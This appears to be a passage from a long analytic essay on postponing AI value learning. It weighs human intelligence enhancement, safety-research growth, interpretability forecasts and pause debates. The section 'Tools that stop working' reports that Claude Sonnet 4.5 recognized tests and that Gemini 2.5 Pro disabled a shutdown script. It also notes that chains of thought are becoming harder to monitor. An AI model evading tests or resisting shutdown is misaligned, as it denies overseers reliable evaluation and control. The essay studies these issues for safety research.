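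Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ among unrelated people that the score accounts for. The formula divides R² by 2 because the embryos are siblings. An embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part that depends on which of their genes it inherits. Each part contributes about half of the variation in scores across the population, but the parental average is the same for all of a couple's embryos, so the couple can select only on the random part.

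With ten embryos, m(n) is 1.54. If R² is 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.158, or about 3.7 IQ points. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, for which m(n) is 1.16 and the gain is 2.8 points.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, reached slightly lower figures by simulation. They randomly paired genomes from a group of young Greek men, generated ten artificial embryos for each of 500 pairs, and scored them. The score accounted for 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. On average, the best of ten embryos was about 3 IQ points above the mean, and the best of five about 2.5.

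These are averages, and individual results vary widely. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even with a score that accounted for 15 percent of the variation in IQ, a child selected from ten embryos of average parents would have about a one in four chance of a below-average IQ. They also tested selection for height, for which scores were much more accurate than for IQ, using adult siblings in 28 families. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

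Scores for IQ have improved since then. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes one that accounts for 16.4 percent of the variation in a reasoning test among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, advertised a model that can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. The company says its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variation. The formula gives the same gain for that figure, so the company's arithmetic is sound, but the 19 percent itself may not be right.

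| Basis for R² | R² | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Upper limit estimated from siblings | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor* | 16.4% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Upper limit estimated from unrelated people | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |

### Why scores are weaker within families

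Dividing by 2 accounts for the smaller genetic differences between siblings, but it assumes that the score predicts as well within a family as among strangers, which is usually false for intelligence. Suppose some variants are more common in parents with a lot of schooling, who also read to their children more. Their children get both the variants and the reading, so in a study of unrelated people, some of the effect of the reading will look like an effect of the variants. This makes the score better at predicting differences between families, but the improvement doesn't help a couple choose an embryo, since any child of theirs would grow up in the same home.

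Other influences have the same effect. Genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and similar circumstances, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. According to *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026), the environment accounts for 10 to 65 percent of such predictions. If half of the 16.4 percent in the table came from differences between families, the gain with ten embryos would be 4.7 points instead of 6.6.

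The same problem explains why estimates of the upper limit have fallen. Gwern's *Embryo selection* used data on unrelated people, in which common variants accounted for at least 33 percent of the variation in intelligence, and estimated a maximum gain of 9 IQ points with ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* instead uses a study of siblings, in which the figure was 14 percent, and estimates a maximum gain of about 6 points, however many people geneticists study. For comparison, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

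Nucleus claims more than this supposed maximum of 14 percent, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The company raised its figure to correct for the test's unreliability and so estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. The 14 percent seems to refer to uncorrected test results, so the same correction would raise it too.

Researchers also don't fully understand what the scores measure. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* cites an analysis of genetic variants associated with higher intelligence in children who carried them. When only the parents carried these variants, they tended to be associated with lower intelligence in the children. This is hard to explain biologically, and the critique suggests that the data may contain a hidden source of error. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied, and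 Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry.

A week before Nucleus announced its model, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that its service can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

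### From a selected embryo to a researcher

For alignment research, the number of people with exceptionally high IQs matters more than the average IQ. If 1,000 children of average parents each gained 7 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the expected number with an IQ above 145 would rise from one or two to five or six. If tens of thousands of families used the method, it could noticeably increase the supply of exceptional researchers, but it would not produce people more intelligent than Einstein.

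According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, only hundreds of children had been born after such screening as of 2025, and the oldest known were just over five. If a researcher needs 25 years to grow up and train, the oldest would be ready around 2045, and a child from an embryo selected today would be ready around 2052.

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would only roughly double the gain, to about 15 points with Nucleus's claimed accuracy. Karavani and colleagues, who use a simpler approximation, expect it to grow by a factor of 1.7. Women can't supply a thousand eggs, but companies are trying to grow eggs from blood cells. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* describes this as a priority for Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another company that scores embryos for IQ.

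Lab-grown eggs could also allow repeated selection. Technicians would select the highest-scoring embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and create the next generation without waiting for anyone to grow up. Each round would add to the gain, but errors in the score would also accumulate, and the score would become less reliable as the embryos differed more from the people geneticists based it on. The last generation would still need 25 years to become researchers. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update, who apparently had ordinary generations in mind, guessed that selection could produce much smarter people within a century or two.

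### Gene editing

Editing could in principle go further than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to change a single gene to protect the children from HIV, whereas intelligence depends on a very large number of variants with tiny effects.

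Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 equally common and equally important variants together account for 19 percent of the variation in IQ. Replacing one copy of one variant would change a child's expected IQ by about 0.09 points, so a gain of 10 points would require more than 100 successful edits. Each edit might also damage DNA elsewhere. Anomaly, whose company sells selection, thinks that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

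Gene editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection. A variant may predict intelligence just because people usually inherit it together with a nearby variant that affects intelligence. Selecting an embryo with the first variant usually selects the second too, but editing only the first would not affect intelligence.

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is even harder. In 2025, American doctors treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one gene in his liver. To raise intelligence, doctors would have to make many changes in a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. Some of the relevant variants probably shape the brain as it grows, so changing them in an adult would be too late.

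### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine. The idea is attractive to people who want enhancement soon, because an implant could help an adult researcher within months. But the successes so far have restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023, a woman who could no longer speak clearly used an implant from a Stanford University team to communicate at 62 words per minute. This was a great improvement for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute.

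Raising a healthy person's ability is a different problem because she can already read, speak and type. A faster connection to a computer would save her some time but would not obviously make her reason better. To improve her reasoning, an implant would have to change the activity of the right neurons in the right way, and neuroscientists don't know what changes to make.

The hardware also reaches very little of the brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that implanted electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time. A human brain has 86 billion, so an array covers about one in 86 million. Adding electrodes would cause more damage, because each thread has to penetrate brain tissue. It is also often hard to tell which neuron produced a signal. These limits don't rule out enhancement by implant, but unlike with embryo selection, no evidence supports an estimate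 of the gain.

### Whole-brain emulation

An emulated researcher would be no smarter than the original, but people could copy her and might be able to run her faster than a living brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses the hope that this would provide more of the human thinking that people already trust.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate her style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory itself, or report that it had none. The difference matters for alignment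 because people would trust an emulated researcher for thinking as the original does, and a good imitation would not justify that trust.

Researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of its neurons' activity, which have to come from a living brain. To make a connectome, they preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image them with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice.

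| Brain | Neurons | Wiring maps | Recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete | About half of the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing in progress | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons |
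| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 neurons | Very small areas, in hospital patients |

The cubic millimeter of human brain is less than a millionth of the whole. A map of an entire human brain at this resolution would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and checking one by hand costs about $1,000. Schons estimates that mapping a whole brain for a billion dollars would require lowering the full cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

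The outlook for a mouse connectome has changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that one would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. AI programs now trace neurons with much less human help, and new methods enlarge the tissue and label each neuron, so Schons considers about five years and $100 million possible. Elsewhere in the essay, he projects that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions.

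### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other or when they fire. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Recordings last minutes or hours, and the common optical methods are too slow to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which they can't yet do even in small animals.

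To learn how a brain's wiring relates to its activity, researchers need data on both from the same animal. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain. That project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Most brain models leave out the hormone-like chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs.

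Computing power is a smaller obstacle than wiring data, as a 2024 project at Fudan University in China illustrates. The team simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time, and an emulated researcher at that speed would need 120 years to do a year's work. The more serious problem was that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. A fruit fly model with real wiring did better in one respect, reproducing the brain activity behind feeding and grooming, but the modelers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the virtual fly could not fly or learn.

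Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests that a mouse brain could be emulated in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human brain in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because the work consists of many successive steps with physical tissue, and chemical processes limit how fast those steps can go.

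These dates are for a generic human brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. A generic emulation would have no reputation and no training in mathematics. It would have to learn, and long-term learning is among the things current models do worst. Copying a particular trusted researcher would take longer. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share human values, but AI has advanced so fast that he is no longer sure emulation would help.

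### Delay, access and law

The most common objection is that enhancement will come too late. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years. Embryo selection and emulation would both take much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development and that the race to superintelligence has to stop first. Even then, they expect many enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve alignment. A child selected today would be 25 around 2052, so a pause that relied on embryo selection would probably have to last until at least 2060.

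A commenter on MIRI's update replied that the slowness is a reason to start early. If a pause is short or fragile, a field that already has trained people could make much better use of it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Access is also unequal. A full cycle of embryo sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, and most customers are wealthy people in the technology industry. Alignment research may need only a few hundred exceptional people, so unequal access would not by itself defeat the plan. But it would leave a small, privileged group to make decisions about AI for everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but that the risk is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their abilities rise slowly, and they work in a well-designed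 institution.

The law restricts some methods much more than others. In the United States, companies can sell embryo scores for intelligence with little regulation. But since 2015, Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, which do not include low intelligence. A government worried enough about AI to halt its development might also change these laws. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest leaving the argument over enhancement until after a halt, and say that people who oppose enhancement can still support a halt.

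### Wisdom and values

Increasing people's intelligence may not improve their judgment, just as greater intelligence may not make an AI moral. MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

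Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people start with ordinary human motives, which an AI lacks. This reply answers the worry about morality better than the worry about judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can tell a sound idea from an attractive one, but the embryo scores predict results on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. That kind of reasoning probably overlaps with good judgment, but the studies behind the scores don't measure how much.

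Enhancement could also change what people value. Critics who see highly enhanced people as a new species expect this, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that modest enhancement would leave the brain's basic structure and emotions as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about embryo selection. A gain of 7 points is smaller than the usual difference between siblings, and people don't assume that the more intelligent sibling has alien values. But a gain that small would not produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Any method strong enough to take someone well beyond Einstein would have no precedent in human experience, so the comparison with siblings would no longer apply.

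Emulation carries its own risk because most brain models omit chemicals such as dopamine, which affects motivation. An emulation that models these chemicals slightly wrong might solve mathematical problems as well as the original person but care about different things. Its makers could compare its answers with a living person's, but they would again face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that the same behavior can come from different values.

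Suppose an enhancement succeeded and the enhanced people came to think that some widely shared value was a mistake. They might have understood something that others had missed, or the enhancement might have altered them. Other people would have to decide which, despite being less able than the people they were judging.

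## Whether waiting produces the tools: records and forecasts

If developers waited several decades for enhanced researchers before teaching AI systems human values, people would still have to build the other tools. So far, the people building them have depended on funding, customers and increasingly capable AI systems to study. Most of those systems are full of human models, so developers who postponed value learning would give up part of what has made the tools improve.

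### What moves each tool

Interpretability has grown because researchers joined the field and had new language models to work on. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of DeepMind, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Companies also have commercial reasons to support it. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the law sometimes rules out opaque models for mortgage decisions because lenders have to explain those decisions. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hoped interpretability would give the company an advantage in industries that value explanations. But a bank that has to explain a refused loan doesn't need a tool that can tell whether a model is serving a customer or steering her, so the companies that buy AI won't necessarily pay for the tools value learning requires.

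Formal methods now improve largely because general AI improves, as ARIA concluded when it changed its program. Demand for software that resists attack gives companies a reason to use the improved methods.

Nothing comparable drives progress in the theory of values and agents. The work needs little equipment and has no obvious customers, so it depends on a few people having the right ideas, and more money helps only if there is someone suitable to hire. Money can speed up the laboratory work on human enhancement, but enhanced children would still take as long to grow up.

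### Papers, people and money

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified each one from its title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting this year's NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place. The number of safety papers grew from 9 to 999, doubling about once a year. Georgetown University researchers had earlier found a share of about 2 percent for 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), but they covered all AI research and used a broader definition of safety that included ethics.

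The growth has been uneven. Across all years, the conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability and only 27 on agent foundations, the study of how goal-directed systems reason. It has no separate category for formal verification. The real gap between interpretability and theory is probably smaller, because the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Most of the recent growth comes from authors without ties to the safety organizations and funders that the count tracks. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had authors with such ties, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The newcomers may be good researchers, but the count doesn't measure how much their work would help with a system far more capable than today's.

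The number of people has grown more slowly. In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and the number had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, it takes more than three and a half years to double. These are rough guesses from staff pages and published work, and they leave out people at large companies who work on safety part time.

Funding is growing fastest. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest, gave $409 million and may give $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million. The listed amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. The 2026 figures are partly guesswork.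 According to the notes to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the estimate for Longview Philanthropy came from doubling how much a total on its website grew in half a year.

If these figures are roughly right, funders will have three times as much money to spend in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of experienced researchers they can fund will grow far less. Some of the money can pay for computing or training new researchers, but both take time to produce results.

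AI companies' spending is harder to find out. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke classified 378 publications by title and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers objected that he had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore appear to care more about safety just by keeping more of its other research secret.

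### When the systems grow too

More research produces adequate tools only if the tools improve faster than the systems grow in complexity. Suppose interpretability tools can cover a quarter of what developers need to understand about a system, and the amount they can cover doubles every year. If the system stays the same, the tools will cover half of it after one year and all of it after two. But if the complexity of new systems, and with it the amount to understand, doubles every six months, there will be sixteen times as much to understand after two years. The tools will have improved only fourfold, so their coverage will have fallen to a sixteenth.

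In general, coverage after t years is

¼ × (a/b)^t,

where a is the factor by which the tools improve each year and b is the factor by which the systems grow.

| Growth in the systems' complexity | Coverage after one year | Coverage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Doubles every year | 25% | 25% |
| 3.3 times a year | 15% | 9% |
| Doubles every six months | 12.5% | 6% |

The third row uses a real growth rate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Computing power is only a stand-in for complexity, since a model trained with twice as much isn't necessarily twice as hard to understand.

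The model also shows how delaying a freeze lengthens the wait that follows. If the systems double in complexity every six months, coverage halves each year, and developers need one more year after the freeze to make up for each halving. They would wait two years if they froze the systems today, three if they froze them a year from now, and so on.

A quarter is also a generous starting point. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would put coverage at no more than 3 percent, and it would have to double five times to be complete. A complete list of concepts would still not show how the model combines them. Anthropic had traced only a small number of these combinations, mostly by hand, and expected to find millions.

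Measuring tools and systems on one scale omits which parts of a system the tools cover. An auditor who wants to know how a system represents its user needs only the relevant part, which the tools might reach at 5 percent coverage or still miss at 95 percent. The scale also doesn't suit every tool. A proof that splits a network into cases can become twice as hard with each added unit, so formal verification could fall behind much faster than the table shows. A theory of what people value doesn't fall behind in this way, because people don't become more complicated when a company trains a larger model.

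The most doubtful assumption is that the tools would keep doubling if the systems stopped growing. Anthropic uses AI to describe the features it finds, so better AI speeds up its interpretability research. If developers froze their systems, the tools might improve more slowly.

### Two forecasts for interpretability

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates such AI might come at least three years before this diagnostic tool.

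He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before moving on to the most powerful AI. In the coverage model, two years would be enough if the tools already covered a quarter of the system, but not if they covered 3 percent.

The target date for Anthropic's goal has not yet passed. Published tests such as *AuditBench* don't suggest that the company is close, though stronger agents or unpublished tools might do better. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because that requires knowing whether a tool detects most of a model's problems, and nobody has a complete list of them.

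Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a much more pessimistic conclusion later the same year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made toward fully reverse-engineering networks. Networks store many concepts in the same neurons, and they partly compensate when researchers disable something, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The newest models also do much of their work over long sequences of written reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods don't handle well. Wiblin summarizes Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team doesn't rule out that it could succeed with more time and investment.

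Amodei and Nanda's team were looking at much the same techniques. Amodei was impressed by how many features researchers could now find and by the first signs of how a model gets from one concept to another. Nanda's team checked whether the features helped with a task and found that they often didn't. The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, judging progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. It found better designs by this measure but couldn't tell how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. The team now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing the autoencoders on practical problems from the start.

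A long wait may not produce good tools. A group can work hard for a year and improve steadily by its own measure without getting closer to what it needs. During a long pause, researchers would have fewer chances to discover this, because nobody would be relying on their tools.

But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that practical tests can also work against understanding. When interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is selected for beating those methods rather than for producing understanding. Value learning needs understanding because developers have to know how a system would use its knowledge of people when it faces situations they haven't tested. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because AGI may come soon. A pause of several decades would weaken that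 reason and favor more ambitious research, though the team says it would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away.

### MIRI's theory program

The best record of forecasts about theory comes from MIRI. For several years it predicted how much progress it would make in each of its research areas, then scored the results from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the scores.

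| Research area | 2015: predicted, then actual | 2016: predicted, then actual | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| How a system can trust a smarter successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance, or staying safe despite design mistakes | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
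| Value specification, or giving a system the right goal | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

Half of the ten predictions were exactly right, and the errors follow a pattern. In the first three areas, which concern how an ideal reasoner would think, MIRI always did at least as well as it had predicted. In the last two, which a value learner needs most, it never did better than predicted and did worse three times out of four. The scores are a rough guide, because MIRI graded itself and each score reflects only the largest result of the year. They do suggest that theorists can make good progress for years without making much in the areas that value learning is supposed to wait for.

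The low predictions for 2017 partly reflect a change of plan. MIRI was moving its researchers to new work that it mostly didn't publish. It hoped to find a way to build AI that people could understand from the ground up, rather than train large networks and try to make sense of them afterward. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and planned to hire around ten more research staff over two years. By 2020 its annual spending had risen above $7.4 million, some of it for moving staff during the pandemic.

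In December 2019 MIRI reported that the new work had made steady progress but produced disappointing concrete results. A year later, Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

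Soares also gave slow progress as part of the reason. He believed alignment researchers were working under a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. Some of MIRI's staff still had hope for the theory. Postponement is meant to remove the deadline, so the failure is weaker evidence against waiting than it first appears. But more time would have helped only if the theory was sound, and after three years MIRI's leaders couldn't tell whether it was.

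Some of the results MIRI valued most in 2020 came from outside the main project. One was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. A value learner has this problem when its model of human choice is slightly wrong. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the earlier theoretical research a clear success and said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. A funder trying to use a long pause well would have had trouble telling in advance which of these to support.

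### Tools that stop working

Developers can also lose tools they already have as models become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests, seen earlier in the blackmail scenario, undermined Anthropic's usual alignment tests before the model's release. According to Google DeepMind's account, the rate of misbehavior dropped to zero. It rose to about 8 percent when researchers partly repaired the test by using a simple interpretability method to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

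Overseers could lose another tool in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" often shows why they behave as they do. DeepMind's researchers relied on it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model had math problems to finish, and its reasoning showed that it was confused about whether finishing them or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Such investigations only work while models write down what actually guides them. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

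Freezing all AI systems would prevent such losses, because a tool that works on a model will keep working on that model. Postponing value learning would not prevent them, because developers could still build more powerful systems that didn't model people. However, these systems might be worse at recognizing tests, because people set up tests for a reason.

### Whether research needs frontier models

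Nobody has tried postponement, so these records don't show how fast the tools would improve under it. Interpretability in particular developed alongside systems that model people, though its early work, from about 2014 to 2020, was mostly on image classifiers. For example, researchers found a neuron that detected cars by responding to wheels underneath a car body. Photographs often show people, but modeling their beliefs or wishes does little to help classify the images, so researchers could probably have developed these first methods without human models.

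Many of the problems researchers now study would be much harder to find in such a system, because hiding an objective from raters or recognizing a test usually requires some idea of what people are looking for. Developers also couldn't use these systems to practice telling whether an AI is serving people or steering them, because the systems would do neither. They would have to keep some language models for research or go on studying existing ones.

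DeepMind's team welcomes more capable models for the same reason. These models show signs of scheming and of awareness that they are being tested, which earlier models didn't, so they give researchers more realistic problems to work on. When today's models offer only a poor version of a problem, the team usually advises waiting for better ones. It is therefore waiting for more capable models so that it can build the tools that, under postponement, would have to come first.

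Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) makes the strongest case against stopping. She argues that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to test their ideas and correct what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to testing on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she says, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few small experiments. Belrose considers the results poor and cites MIRI's own verdict on its research. She expects a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment would refute them.

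The comparison is not as close as she suggests. The field was tiny in those years, with perhaps a few dozen full-time researchers in 2015, so a shortage of people may explain as much as a shortage of models. A pause now would also leave researchers with far better models than they had before 2020. *We're Not Ready*, an essay more sympathetic to pausing, argues that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of its time. Researchers have since learned to train hidden goals and awareness of tests into openly available models, so they can study some problems before these arise on their own. But the trouble with testing Sonnet 4.5 supports Belrose, because researchers needed a more capable model to see how badly an existing method could fail.

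This disagreement affects both whether and when to pause. Those who would pause later point out that waiting would give researchers more powerful models to study. In the coverage model, researchers would also have more to understand, and each year of delay would add a year to the wait.

Belrose also warns about how a pause would end. If governments halted AI training but not chip development, the computing power that a given sum buys would keep doubling about every two and a half years, making it 16 times as great after ten years. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and tools that had only just caught up with the old systems would have to work on much larger ones. She fears that AI would then advance too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes. Governments could avoid this by also restricting chips or by ending the pause gradually, but Belrose doubts that they would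 manage it that carefully.

MIRI agrees that alignment research has a poor record but draws the opposite conclusion. Since 2023, it has sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people's understanding of it has "drastically changed" and they can keep such systems out of the hands of reckless or malicious people. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI believes the field is far from understanding enough and that going ahead anyway would very likely kill everyone, but it doesn't claim that a halt would reliably produce the missing knowledge.

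Belrose and MIRI disagree mainly about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Belrose expects AI to improve gradually, so that researchers can use systems they already trust to help align slightly more capable ones. She also thinks training corrects many problems, because it adjusts every part of a network directly and should tend to remove secret plans that don't improve performance. If so, developers have less need to wait for better tools. If MIRI is right that there would be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake, developers can't rely on trial and error for the most serious problems.

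Some researchers would change the order of the work rather than stop it. They expect AGI to resemble the human brain more than a language model, with a general learning algorithm like the cortex's and a separate set of built-in drives. They want to work out which drives would make such a system kind or obedient before anyone works out the learning algorithm. Learning more about the algorithm, they argue, would barely help anyone choose the drives. They also doubt that people can leave the problem until it becomes urgent, because societies often fail to solve even obvious, severe problems.

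This is almost the reverse of postponing value learning. It also gives researchers something to study without a frontier model. The drives of people and other animals depend largely on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and neuroscientists have already found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and care for the young. How much this would help depends on whether AGI turns out to work like a brain, and today's leading systems are still language models.

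## Whether an AI that does not model people could help: the arguments

Alignment researchers now use language models to describe features, write verifiers and search for proofs. During a postponement, they would have to work without new language models, but they could still use systems that don't model people. A system that designs better microscopes and proves hard theorems might make up for much of the loss. But alignment is largely about people, and such a system is safe only as long as it doesn't model them.

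### Why STEM AI may be useless for alignment

Hubinger judged eleven proposals for building advanced AI partly by what each would achieve if it worked. He argued that building nothing is safe but does not reduce the danger from everyone else's AI, so a proposal should lower the overall risk. It could do this by showing others how to build safe AI, helping with later alignment research, or giving its developers a lead large enough to reduce the risk some other way.

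STEM AI might provide the lead, but it is the only one of the eleven proposals that "can't be used to do alignment work". Its developers trust it because it doesn't think about people at all. They would lose that reason for trust if they had it work out how to align an AI with people, because that work requires thinking about people.

The system could also make matters worse. Suppose it designs chips that cost a tenth as much as today's. Once the designs spread, many more companies can afford to train very powerful models without knowing any better how to align them. Hubinger calls this a vulnerable world. The developers could keep the designs secret, but then the plan would fail if they leaked.

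On Arbital, Yudkowsky likewise called the behaviorist genie's limit on modeling minds "a very severe restriction" that would block obvious ways to make progress on identifying values. The limit is wider than a ban on human models, because it also restricts what the AI can understand about cognitive science, other AI systems and itself.

The skeptical commenter on the Arbital page was Paul Christiano, according to an archived copy. He thought the idea could wait until researchers ran out of urgent problems. In his view, it would matter only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI failed and a very well-coordinated group or world accepted the loss of usefulness. He also argued that an approach to control that breaks down once an AI starts thinking about people has some deep fault that will probably cause trouble in another way.

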